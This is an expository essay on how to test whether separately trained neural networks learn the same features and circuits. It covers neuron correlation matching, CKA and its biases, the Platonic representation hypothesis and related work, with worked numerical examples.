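# How to show that different neural networks learn the same features and circuits

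## The claim of universality and what would prove it

Universality is the claim that neural networks trained separately develop the same internal parts, connected in the same way. It is a central hypothesis of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internals to work out how it computes its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture (its layout), training data and training objective, but they don't design its internals by hand. Those form during training, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until the network performs well. Two training runs can produce networks that behave almost identically, but how closely their internals match is an open question.

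### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight (a number that training has set), adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many image networks that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron $j$ therefore computes

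$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big),$$

where the $a_i$ are the outputs of the previous layer, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $b_j$ is the constant. The result $a_j$ is the neuron's activation on that input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve, usually as a neuron or a direction. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.8 of one neuron plus 0.6 of another, and a single neuron is the simplest case. This usage of "feature" comes from *Zoom In*, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a feature meaningful if it really responds to a property that people can put into words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead define features as the units of representation that do not break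 down into simpler independent factors, whether or not humans have a word for them. On their definition, two networks could share a feature that nobody can describe, which would make the sharing much harder to check.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. A single weight connects two neurons in adjacent layers. The weight between two directions $u$ and $v$ in those layers is $uWv^{T}$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights between the layers. A convolutional image network applies each neuron across the whole image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.

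Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so nobody can read it as any one of them. Ablation means removing or neutralising a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero, to see what the model can no longer do.

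### The claim in "Zoom In"

*Zoom In*, a March 2020 essay by Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI, made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are their fundamental units. The second is that weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They labelled all three speculative and modelled them on the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. The last of Schwann's claims turned out to be badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even at that risk.

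Olah and colleagues had some grounds for the third claim. Researchers widely accept that the first layer of a vision network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, which detect small striped patches at a given angle. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for only the first layer to be similar across networks. Olah and colleagues had also found a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several architectures and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's pictures of objects. But they called this evidence anecdotal and wrote that they had not yet compared models enough to say whether those low-level features were typical or exceptional.

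How far universality holds affects how researchers should do interpretability. If it holds in its strongest form, Olah and colleagues suggest, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look entries up when a new network arrives. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Months of manual work on the details of one circuit would then make less sense, and Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, would shift the effort to automated methods that researchers can rerun on each model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the question would still matter under full automation, because a field with thousands of automatically mapped circuits would need a way to say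 which of them are alike. Universality also matters to theorists, since *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what the systems have in common, and so should allow a description simpler than any one model. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes an earlier report of unrelated circuits in small networks trained on modular addition, but also considers what would follow if the report were right. If small networks can solve one task with circuits that have nothing in common, a single large language model may hold many such circuits for the same task at once, and finding them all could be combinatorially hard.

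### The standard of proof, and a worked example

Earlier work had shown that different networks develop highly correlated neurons, but Olah and colleagues did not regard this as definitive evidence of universality. They proposed that researchers first establish what each of several features responds to, as they do for curve detectors with seven separate arguments. Researchers would then show rigorously that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. To establish that circuits are also universal, researchers would need to find the analogous features over several layers of several models and show that the same structure of weights connects them in each.

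The phrase about correlated features is the main difficulty. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector and a sophisticated dog body detector, which could correlate strongly even though they differ in important ways. Suppose that the fur detector is in one network and the dog detector is in another, and that a researcher runs both on the same 10,000 image patches, recording only whether each detector fires.

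| | Fur detector fires | Fur detector silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog detector fires | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Dog detector silent | 150 | 8,850 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |

For two yes-or-no variables the Pearson correlation is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

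$$r = \frac{950 \times 8{,}850 - 50 \times 150}{\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 9{,}000 \times 1{,}100 \times 8{,}900}} \approx 0.89.$$

The two detectors disagree on all 200 patches that can distinguish the two hypotheses, despite a correlation of 0.89 and agreement on 98% of the patches overall. Most of that agreement comes from patches with neither fur nor dogs, and nearly all the rest comes from ordinary furry dogs, on which both detectors should fire. Of the 200 patches, 150 show fur without a dog (a bear, a rug) and 50 show a dog's body without visible fur.

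The correlation also depends on the pictures. If the collection had happened to contain no bears or rugs, the 150 fur-only patches would drop out and the correlation would rise to about 0.97, with no change in either network. It therefore helps to find or construct images that show fur without a dog, or a dog without visible fur, while a larger sample of the same kind of images does not help much. We will call the fur detector a correlate of the dog detector, because it fires on many of the same inputs but responds to a different property. An analogue would respond to the same property, be built in the same way from earlier features, and serve the same purposes in later layers.

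The weights give a second way to separate the pair. A dog-body detector should draw on earlier detectors for legs and heads as well as fur, and feed later neurons that recognise breeds, whereas a fur detector should draw on fine textures and feed neurons for bears and cats too. Ablation gives a third way. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), observation establishes associations between components and behaviour, while an intervention such as ablation supports claims about how the edit changes some measure of behaviour over a chosen set of inputs. The choice of inputs again matters, because ablating either detector might do similar damage on average if most of the inputs are furry dogs.

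Matching features between networks is already hard, but there are two reasons to ask for matching weights over several layers as well. First, two networks can detect the same property by different computations. Second, a match over several layers is much less likely to happen by accident. If a researcher pairs the wrong features in one layer, the weights into and out of them should fail to line up with the pairings in adjacent layers.

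This standard is still informal. *Zoom In* does not say how many models count as many, how close two grids of weights must be to count as the same, or what score to expect by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, make some of this more precise, but only for comparisons of activations. They treat each test of similarity as a criterion that accepts or rejects a pair of models, and call one criterion stronger than another if every pair it accepts also passes the other. A pair can therefore meet a weak criterion and fail a stronger one, so two studies of the same pair can reach opposite verdicts without either having made a mistake. For models that are retrained repeatedly, they fix how each model is trained (its data distribution, amount of data, model class, objective and training procedure) and call agreement reliable at level $1-\delta$ if independent runs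 of the two models meet the criterion with at least that probability. At $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of such pairs would have to pass, which a single match between two networks cannot establish.

### What it means for two models to agree

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses in which two networks can be "the same". Networks agree functionally if they produce the same outputs for the same inputs. They agree algorithmically if they use the same computational steps; two networks might both sort strings correctly but by entirely different methods. They agree representationally if they contain the same information, for example if every language model encodes a word's absolute position in the text. They agree in implementation if their individual components match, for example if a particular neuron in one model does the same specialised job as a particular neuron in another. Gurnee and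 colleagues add that each kind of agreement is usually a matter of degree.

Two networks can easily agree in one of these senses but not in another. They can hold the same information and use it differently, or hold it in a form that no single neuron represents. *Zoom In* makes a demanding claim, because networks with matching features joined by matching weights agree in implementation and, as far as the circuit extends, in algorithm. Much of the evidence that people cite for universality concerns only representation.

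*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of program code, similarly argues that the question "are circuits universal?" mixes up at least three separate questions. The two models it examined had circuitry devoted to the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths and their circuits built up differently over the layers. The study concludes that universality is a property of content and not of computational organisation. This is a broad conclusion to draw from two models. The models also differed in several respects at once, and the study acknowledges that its design cannot isolate which difference mattered.

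A second distinction, from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), is between strong and weak universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The paper's experiments on small networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups supported the weak form and gave evidence against the strong one. Bereska and Gavves use the same distinction and list random seeds, hyperparameters and architecture among the things that could make the details vary.

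Weak universality can be trivially true, because any two networks that solve the same task share some principle if they are described abstractly enough, even if it is only that both solve the task. A finding of weak universality is informative to the extent that the principle is stated precisely enough for a network to violate it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the labels differently in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They use "weak" for convergence in algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even where the internal representations differ, and "strong" for convergence of the representations themselves towards a common form. They count recurring features and circuits as support for the weak claim, and say that the strong claim is less well supported and usually rests on representational similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. A circuit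 that reappears with the same features and weights in ten networks would therefore be evidence for strong universality under the 2023 definitions, but for weak universality under the survey's. From here on, "strong" and "weak" have their 2023 meanings, which fit the *Zoom In* standard better because they are about features and circuits.

### Trott's five correspondences

Trott asks what part of a finding about one language model could carry over to another. Suppose researchers trace some behaviour of a model to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Their result is a list of positions, such as layer 3, head 1 and layer 4, head 2. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in a second model.

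He proposes five kinds of correspondence, borrowing the approach from neurophysiologists, who classify cells in animals whose nervous systems also differ in detail. Components correspond functionally if they meet the same definition of what they do, wherever they are. They correspond developmentally if they emerge at a similar point in training, and positionally if they sit at a similar depth, counted either in layers or as a fraction of the whole network. They correspond relationally if they interact with other components in the same way, and configurationally if they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word after it will come next, correspond in several of these ways. They appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and always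 alongside a head that attends to the previous word and interacts with them.

Trott then tried the scheme on a simpler component, the "1-back" head, which attends to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). He used Pythia, a suite of open language models built for research, at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds at each size and 16 checkpoints saved during training. He measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token in sentences from ten English stories. In almost every run, a strong 1-back head emerged at around 1,000 training steps, after roughly two billion tokens, and larger models developed one slightly earlier and more sharply. The curves of this attention over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were far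 less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

The common time of onset is more impressive than the correlations, since any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate highly, whatever causes the rise. Trott also points out that he identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. His experiment therefore does not examine function, the only correspondence he regards as strictly necessary.

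*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, cites work by Rivière and Trott in which position also varied between seeds. The heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word appeared in different layers. The paper argues that researchers can be confident in a link between a mechanism and a behaviour once they have confirmed it throughout training and in different settings.

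Trott treats the four correspondences other than function as additional evidence, reasoning that different systems often reach the same goal by different means, as in evolutionary biology. *Zoom In* sets a stricter standard by requiring the same weights between analogous features, which is in effect relational correspondence. The fur and dog detectors suggest why. They could easily sit in the same layer, appear at the same stage of training, and seem to do the same job on ordinary photographs, but they would differ in their connections to other features.

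### Why the models must be independent

Agreement between two models is evidence of universality only if nothing else explains it, and one other possible explanation is that the models were not really separate. The smallest change that makes a new model is a new seed, the random starting point of training. Gurnee and colleagues list many larger changes, including model size, architecture, the content and order of the data, the loss function and the optimiser. They compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds, assuming that these would be the most similar and so give a rough upper bound on the similarity to expect under larger changes.

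If a feature fails to reappear when only the random seed changes, there is little reason to expect it under new data or a new architecture. Even if it does reappear, the shared training data may be the whole explanation. InceptionV1 was trained to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog because ImageNet contains them, and training any other network on ImageNet also favors dog detectors. Training on photographs of places favors them much less, so a dog detector in a network trained that way would be stronger evidence of universality. Changing the architecture as well makes the test stricter, because it rules out the possibility that the network's layout forced the result.

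A fine-tuned model starts from a base model's finished weights and is trained further on new data, so its features resemble its parent's by descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) detects this descent from the order of the neurons. The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling the neurons along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Two models trained from separate random starts therefore have no reason to keep corresponding neurons at the same number, while a parent and its descendant do. Zhu and colleagues pair up the neurons of two models by similarity and check whether paired neurons tend to have the same number. They applied tests of this kind to 21 models that share the Llama 2 architecture, 12 of them fine-tunes of Llama 2 and nine trained independently, and detected all 69 related pairs among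 the 210. They detected the ancestry of even a fine-tune trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

Models with different names or sizes may also share an origin. Using a second test, which works across architectures, Zhu and colleagues identified the layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from which each layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 derives. Finding a feature in both models therefore does not show that two independent training runs learned it.

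Their definition of independence is nonetheless too broad for testing universality. It considers only the random starting weights, so two models count as independent even if they trained on identical data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs (distillation). That is sensible for tracing who copied whose weights. But a distilled model gets some of its behaviour, and perhaps some of its features, from its teacher, so a match between the two is weaker evidence that networks converge on the same features by themselves.

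Truly separate training runs are also scarce. Trott notes that most developers do not release several seeds of the same model, and that the models that exist reflect commercial and research interests, which makes them a poor sample of the networks that could exist. Pythia is one of the few language model families released with several seeds.

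## Comparing activations: matched neurons and whole-layer similarity

Activations are the easiest thing to compare between two networks, because anyone who can run both networks can record them. Researchers either look for a neuron in one network with similar activations to each neuron in the other, or compute a single number for how similar two whole layers are.

### Matching neurons by correlation

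Neuron matching starts with a collection of inputs, which the researcher runs through both networks. Each neuron yields a long list of activations. The researcher then correlates every list from the first network with every list from the second. For neurons $i$ and $j$ with activation lists $v^i$ and $v^j$, means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the Pearson correlation is

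$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v^i-\mu_i)(v^j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

It doesn't depend on scale, so a neuron whose activations are always twice as large as its partner's still gets a perfect 1.

The last step turns this grid of correlations into pairs, and there are two ways to do it. The researcher can give each neuron its best partner, even if several neurons end up sharing one. Or the researcher can require a one-to-one assignment, choosing the pairs that make the sum of the correlations as large as possible. Suppose that network A has two neurons for faces, while network B has one for faces and one for fences:

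| | B1 (faces) | B2 (fences) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (faces) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A2 (faces) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The best-partner rule matches both A1 and A2 to B1, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The one-to-one rule matches A1 to B1 and leaves A2 with the fence neuron, with a score of 0.2, even though B has a face detector.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) introduced the matching of neurons between networks by the correlation of their activations in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of an image classifier based on AlexNet, changing only the random seed, and the copies were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had a correlation of nearly 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of neurons with no match above 0.5 was 17%, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% in layers one to five, respectively. Matching by mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships,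 gave much the same pairs.

Where the two matching rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a far worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks might use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing, such as six for faces in one and five in the other, so they tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other network. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted a neuron about as well as all of them did. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor however many neurons they used, and they could not say why. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that small groups of neurons can represent the same information in two networks even when the individual neurons differ.

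### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied the best-partner method to language models on a much larger scale. They took five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds, and recorded activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. For each size, they compared every neuron in the first copy, model $a$, with every neuron in each of the other four. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two copies of it required almost ten billion correlations.

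The best of 98,304 candidates will correlate with a neuron to some extent whether or not there is a real counterpart. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer. Every "neuron" in the rotated layer is a random mixture of the real ones. The rotated layer still carries the same information, but its individual axes have no special status. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the correlation with its best real partner minus the correlation with its best rotated partner, averaged over the other models:

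$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_{j\in N(m)}\rho^{a,m}_{i,j} \;-\; \max_{j\in N_R(m)}\bar\rho^{\,a,m}_{i,j}\Big).$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $N(m)$ is the set of neurons in model $m$, $N_R(m)$ is the rotated set, and $\bar\rho$ is a correlation with a rotated neuron. A neuron whose correlations average 0.85 with its real partners and 0.30 with its rotated ones has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

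In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons passed. The paper gives this as 1.23%, although the count works out to 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. One explanation in the paper is that larger models have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small and has less than a third of its share. The neurons that passed were fairly consistent across seeds. On average, their best correlation in the most similar seed was only 0.105 higher than in the least similar seed. More generally, a neuron's closest partner tended to be at a similar depth.

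These low percentages apply to neurons, and the seeds could still share a larger percentage of their features. Every seed could represent the same feature as a direction spread over many neurons, in which case no single neuron would stand out from the rotated ones. Gurnee and colleagues similarly take their result as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does.

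They went on to examine what the universal neurons respond to. They wrote several hundred automatic tests based on labels such as "this token is all capitals", and measured how much of a neuron's variance each label accounted for. Most of the neurons they could classify fell into a few families:

- Unigram neurons, the most common, fire for one word or piece of a word. Alphabet neurons, a subclass, fire for a single letter and more weakly for tokens that start with it, and they exist for 18 of the 26 letters.
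- Previous-token neurons fire according to the token before the current one, for instance if it contains a comma.
- Position neurons follow the absolute position in the text.
- Syntax neurons respond to things like negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to a topic or context, such as places in Canada or text that isn't English.

Universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing, whereas the activations of other neurons (before the final nonlinearity) roughly followed a bell curve.

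### Weights and interventions in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at how neurons affect the output. A language model ends with a matrix that converts its internal state into a score for every token that could come next. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by this matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. Some neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Others lower the scores of such a set, and a third kind raises the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, promoting neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, and suppressing neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern. This is a similarity in weights, but it concerns how many neurons of each kind occur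 at each depth and doesn't match individual neurons across models.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened on a few unusual neurons. One, in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, had very large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the token scores. They fixed its activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values increased the divisor in the model's final normalisation step. This made the model less confident, flattening the next-token probabilities while mostly preserving their order. A neuron in the layer before, with nearly opposite output weights (a cosine similarity of −0.886), made the model more confident. GPT-2 small has a similar pair.

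Another group of neurons switches attention heads off. A head that attends only to the marker at the start of the text adds little to the output, because it copies very little from there. When Gurnee and colleagues removed one neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

These experiments are better evidence of what a neuron does than any correlation, but they used only the first seed of each model. The confidence neuron was also found through its unusual weights, not by matching it to a neuron in another seed. It would support universality if fixing the activations of its best matches in the other four seeds in the same way produced the same flattening.

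It is unclear why many of the paper's universal neurons had near-duplicates within the same model, including 105 that fired for the start-of-text marker. Dedicating so many neurons to one feature seems wasteful. The duplicates may share only one frequent feature, while each also responds to its own set of rarer ones. Few of them had nearly identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues count as evidence for this explanation, but also for another, that the duplicates average out one another's errors. The first explanation matters for telling analogues from correlates. If it is right, two neurons from different seeds could also correlate at 0.9 because of one frequent feature and have nothing else in common.

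### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five copies of GPT-2 small through training, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way). Using 5 million tokens and the same threshold of 0.5, they found that the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. The share depends heavily on the threshold. The final figure was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. These shares aren't comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because they judged universality separately for each pair of models, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four.

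Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early-middle layers. So a match between two seeds at one checkpoint is usually not a temporary coincidence.

The ablation results are harder to accept. Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions a lot, especially in the first layer. Doing the same to all the non-universal neurons reportedly changed very little. Taken literally, this means one can delete about 95% of the neurons in GPT-2's feed-forward layers with little effect on its predictions, which would be very surprising. The paper doesn't describe a comparison with a random set of neurons of the same size, or with neurons that are equally active or have equally large weights. Without these comparisons, it's unclear how much of the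 effect is due to universality, since Gurnee and colleagues had already found that universal neurons tend to have large weights.

### Scores for whole layers

If features are often spread over several neurons, it makes sense to compare whole layers. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted combinations of neurons, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, and it stays the same under any invertible linear remixing of either layer's neurons. This makes the method so permissive that, if both layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, it can generally find perfect correlations between unrelated layers. Common variants therefore discard or downweight the directions in which activations vary little.

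Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is less flexible and has become a standard choice. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two layers, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each neuron's mean. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator takes the covariance of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other (up to a constant), squares them and adds them up. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA is high when pairs of inputs that look alike to one layer also look alike to the other. Rotating a layer, or multiplying all its activations by the same number, makes no difference.

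A high score doesn't identify any shared feature. Suppose one network has a neuron for fur and a neuron for wheels, with uncorrelated activations of equal variance. In the other network, the first neuron computes $(\text{fur}+\text{wheels})/\sqrt2$ and the second computes $(\text{fur}-\text{wheels})/\sqrt2$. CKA is 1, but the best correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is 0.71. The second network represents both properties as directions, but the score doesn't identify those directions or the properties they represent.

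Scores below 1 are even less informative. Suppose two layers share ten independent features, each with a variance of 10, and each layer also has one private feature with a variance of 1. The shared features contribute $10\times10^2=1{,}000$ to the numerator and the private ones contribute nothing, so CKA is $1{,}000/1{,}001\approx0.999$. One feature in eleven has no counterpart, yet this lowers the score by only about 0.001, so the score would be useless to a safety researcher who cared about the private features.

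### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on whole-layer comparisons. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as shadows of the same world. The paper defines a representation as the vectors a model assigns to its inputs, and compares two models by checking whether they treat the same inputs as similar.

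Huh and colleagues mainly measure the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, they find the $k$ inputs with the most similar vectors in the first model, do the same in the second, and record the fraction that appear in both lists. They then average this fraction over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models a set of Wikipedia images and the language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with the vision models, even though they had not been trained on images.

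"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work well enough for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should stop large models from using their spare capacity to form different representations.

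They also give an idealised argument. Consider a model that learns to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together. Under certain conditions, the similarity it assigns them approaches

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

plus a constant, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions, and both models end up with the same similarities.

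Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out much of what an image contains, and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions improved the alignment, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem. They also note that the highest score between vision and language models was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and leave open whether the shortfall is noise or real disagreement.

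The hypothesis concerns only representation, so it doesn't require any neuron or circuit to match.

### Width, depth and calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from the similarity measures themselves. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and width and depth each raise the similarity scores of unrelated representations.

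Take width first. If two layers are unrelated, the true covariance between any neuron in one and any neuron in the other is zero. With $n$ inputs, however, sampling error leaves each measured covariance slightly off, by about $1/(n-1)$ when squared (for activations with a variance of 1). CKA adds up these squared errors over all pairs of neurons. For layers with $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons the expected total is

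$$\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}.$$

For two layers of independent Gaussian noise, both of width $d$, this makes CKA roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, CKA is about 0.5 for two such layers of 1,024 neurons and about 0.8 for two of 4,096 neurons. Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline of $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. With $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, the baseline is just under 0.01, so the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported is well above chance.

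Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, which tends to raise the highest score that arises by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the first model's activations as they are and randomly reorder the inputs for the second, so that the vector for one picture now sits opposite the vector for some unrelated caption. This destroys any real relationship but leaves the width, the number of inputs and the spread of activations unchanged. They repeat it $K$ times to get $K$ null scores, pool these with the real score $s_{\text{obs}}$, and sort the pool from lowest to highest. The threshold $\tau_\alpha$ is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$. With their settings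 of $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 191st of 201. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau_\alpha}{s_{\max}-\tau_\alpha},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. Two unrelated representations get a score above zero at most 5% of the time.

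The correction for the search over layers is to apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recompute the similarity of every pair of layers, and keep the maximum. The maxima from repeated shuffles are the null scores to compare with the real maximum. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because the search inflates the result again.

They reran the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, with 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with the vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive to the distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration. Results for video models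 were similar.

Gröger and colleagues still find that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are or on their overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one, not a refutation. That seems fair, although their claim that the global trend "largely disappears" is a little strong given a correlation of 0.45. They add that similarity has no ground-truth scale, and that the guarantee on false positives fails if the inputs come in related clusters, unless the shuffling takes those clusters into account.

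### Different features that really do correlate

A null baseline can rule out the explanations it is built to control for. If a score is well above the shuffled scores, chance and wide layers don't explain it, and with the right calibration, neither does a search over many layers. The rotated baseline for GPT-2 rules out the possibility that any random direction in the layer would have matched as well as the neuron did.

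Neither baseline can rule out pairs of different features that really are correlated. The fur and dog detectors correlated at 0.89 over 10,000 patches. Shuffling the patches would almost always give a correlation within about 0.03 of zero, so the pair would pass any reasonable permutation test.

This difficulty is closely related to the disjunction problem in philosophy, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes from Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. We would normally say that the state represents dogs and that its occurrence with the horse is a mistake. Correlation alone can't explain why this description is right, because the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light". Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores like those used to support the Platonic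 hypothesis have the same weakness. They look for the answer in how the rest of the system uses the state.

Another, more practical remedy is to change the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activations depend on both the trained model and the data it is given, so the models alone are unlikely to explain how well two sets of activations align. The useful inputs have one suspected property without the other, like the pictures of fur without a dog. If both neurons respond to the same property on those inputs, they don't differ in that respect.

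One neuron in GPT-2 fires on medical text, such as the abstracts of medical papers. Its best match in a model trained from another seed might respond to medical subject matter or to the style of a scientific abstract. Testing the match on physics abstracts and on medical questions from a web forum would show which, but even a million more medical abstracts would not, because they have both properties. Gurnee and colleagues found such differences within a single model, where some near-duplicate neurons for the same word differed in whether they responded to it as a whole word, at the start of a longer word or in the middle of one.

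Researchers should choose the inputs by their properties rather than by how the neurons react. Any two noisy detectors disagree on some inputs, so even true analogues will look different if they are compared only on the inputs where they disagree.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a large-scale test with more discriminating inputs. It points out that 1,024 images and captions are so few that an input's nearest neighbours are often not very close to it. If the collection contains only a handful of cars, a given car's nearest neighbours will be the other cars in both a vision model and a language model. With millions of images, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. The larger collection therefore distinguishes two kinds of similarity that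 the small one did not.

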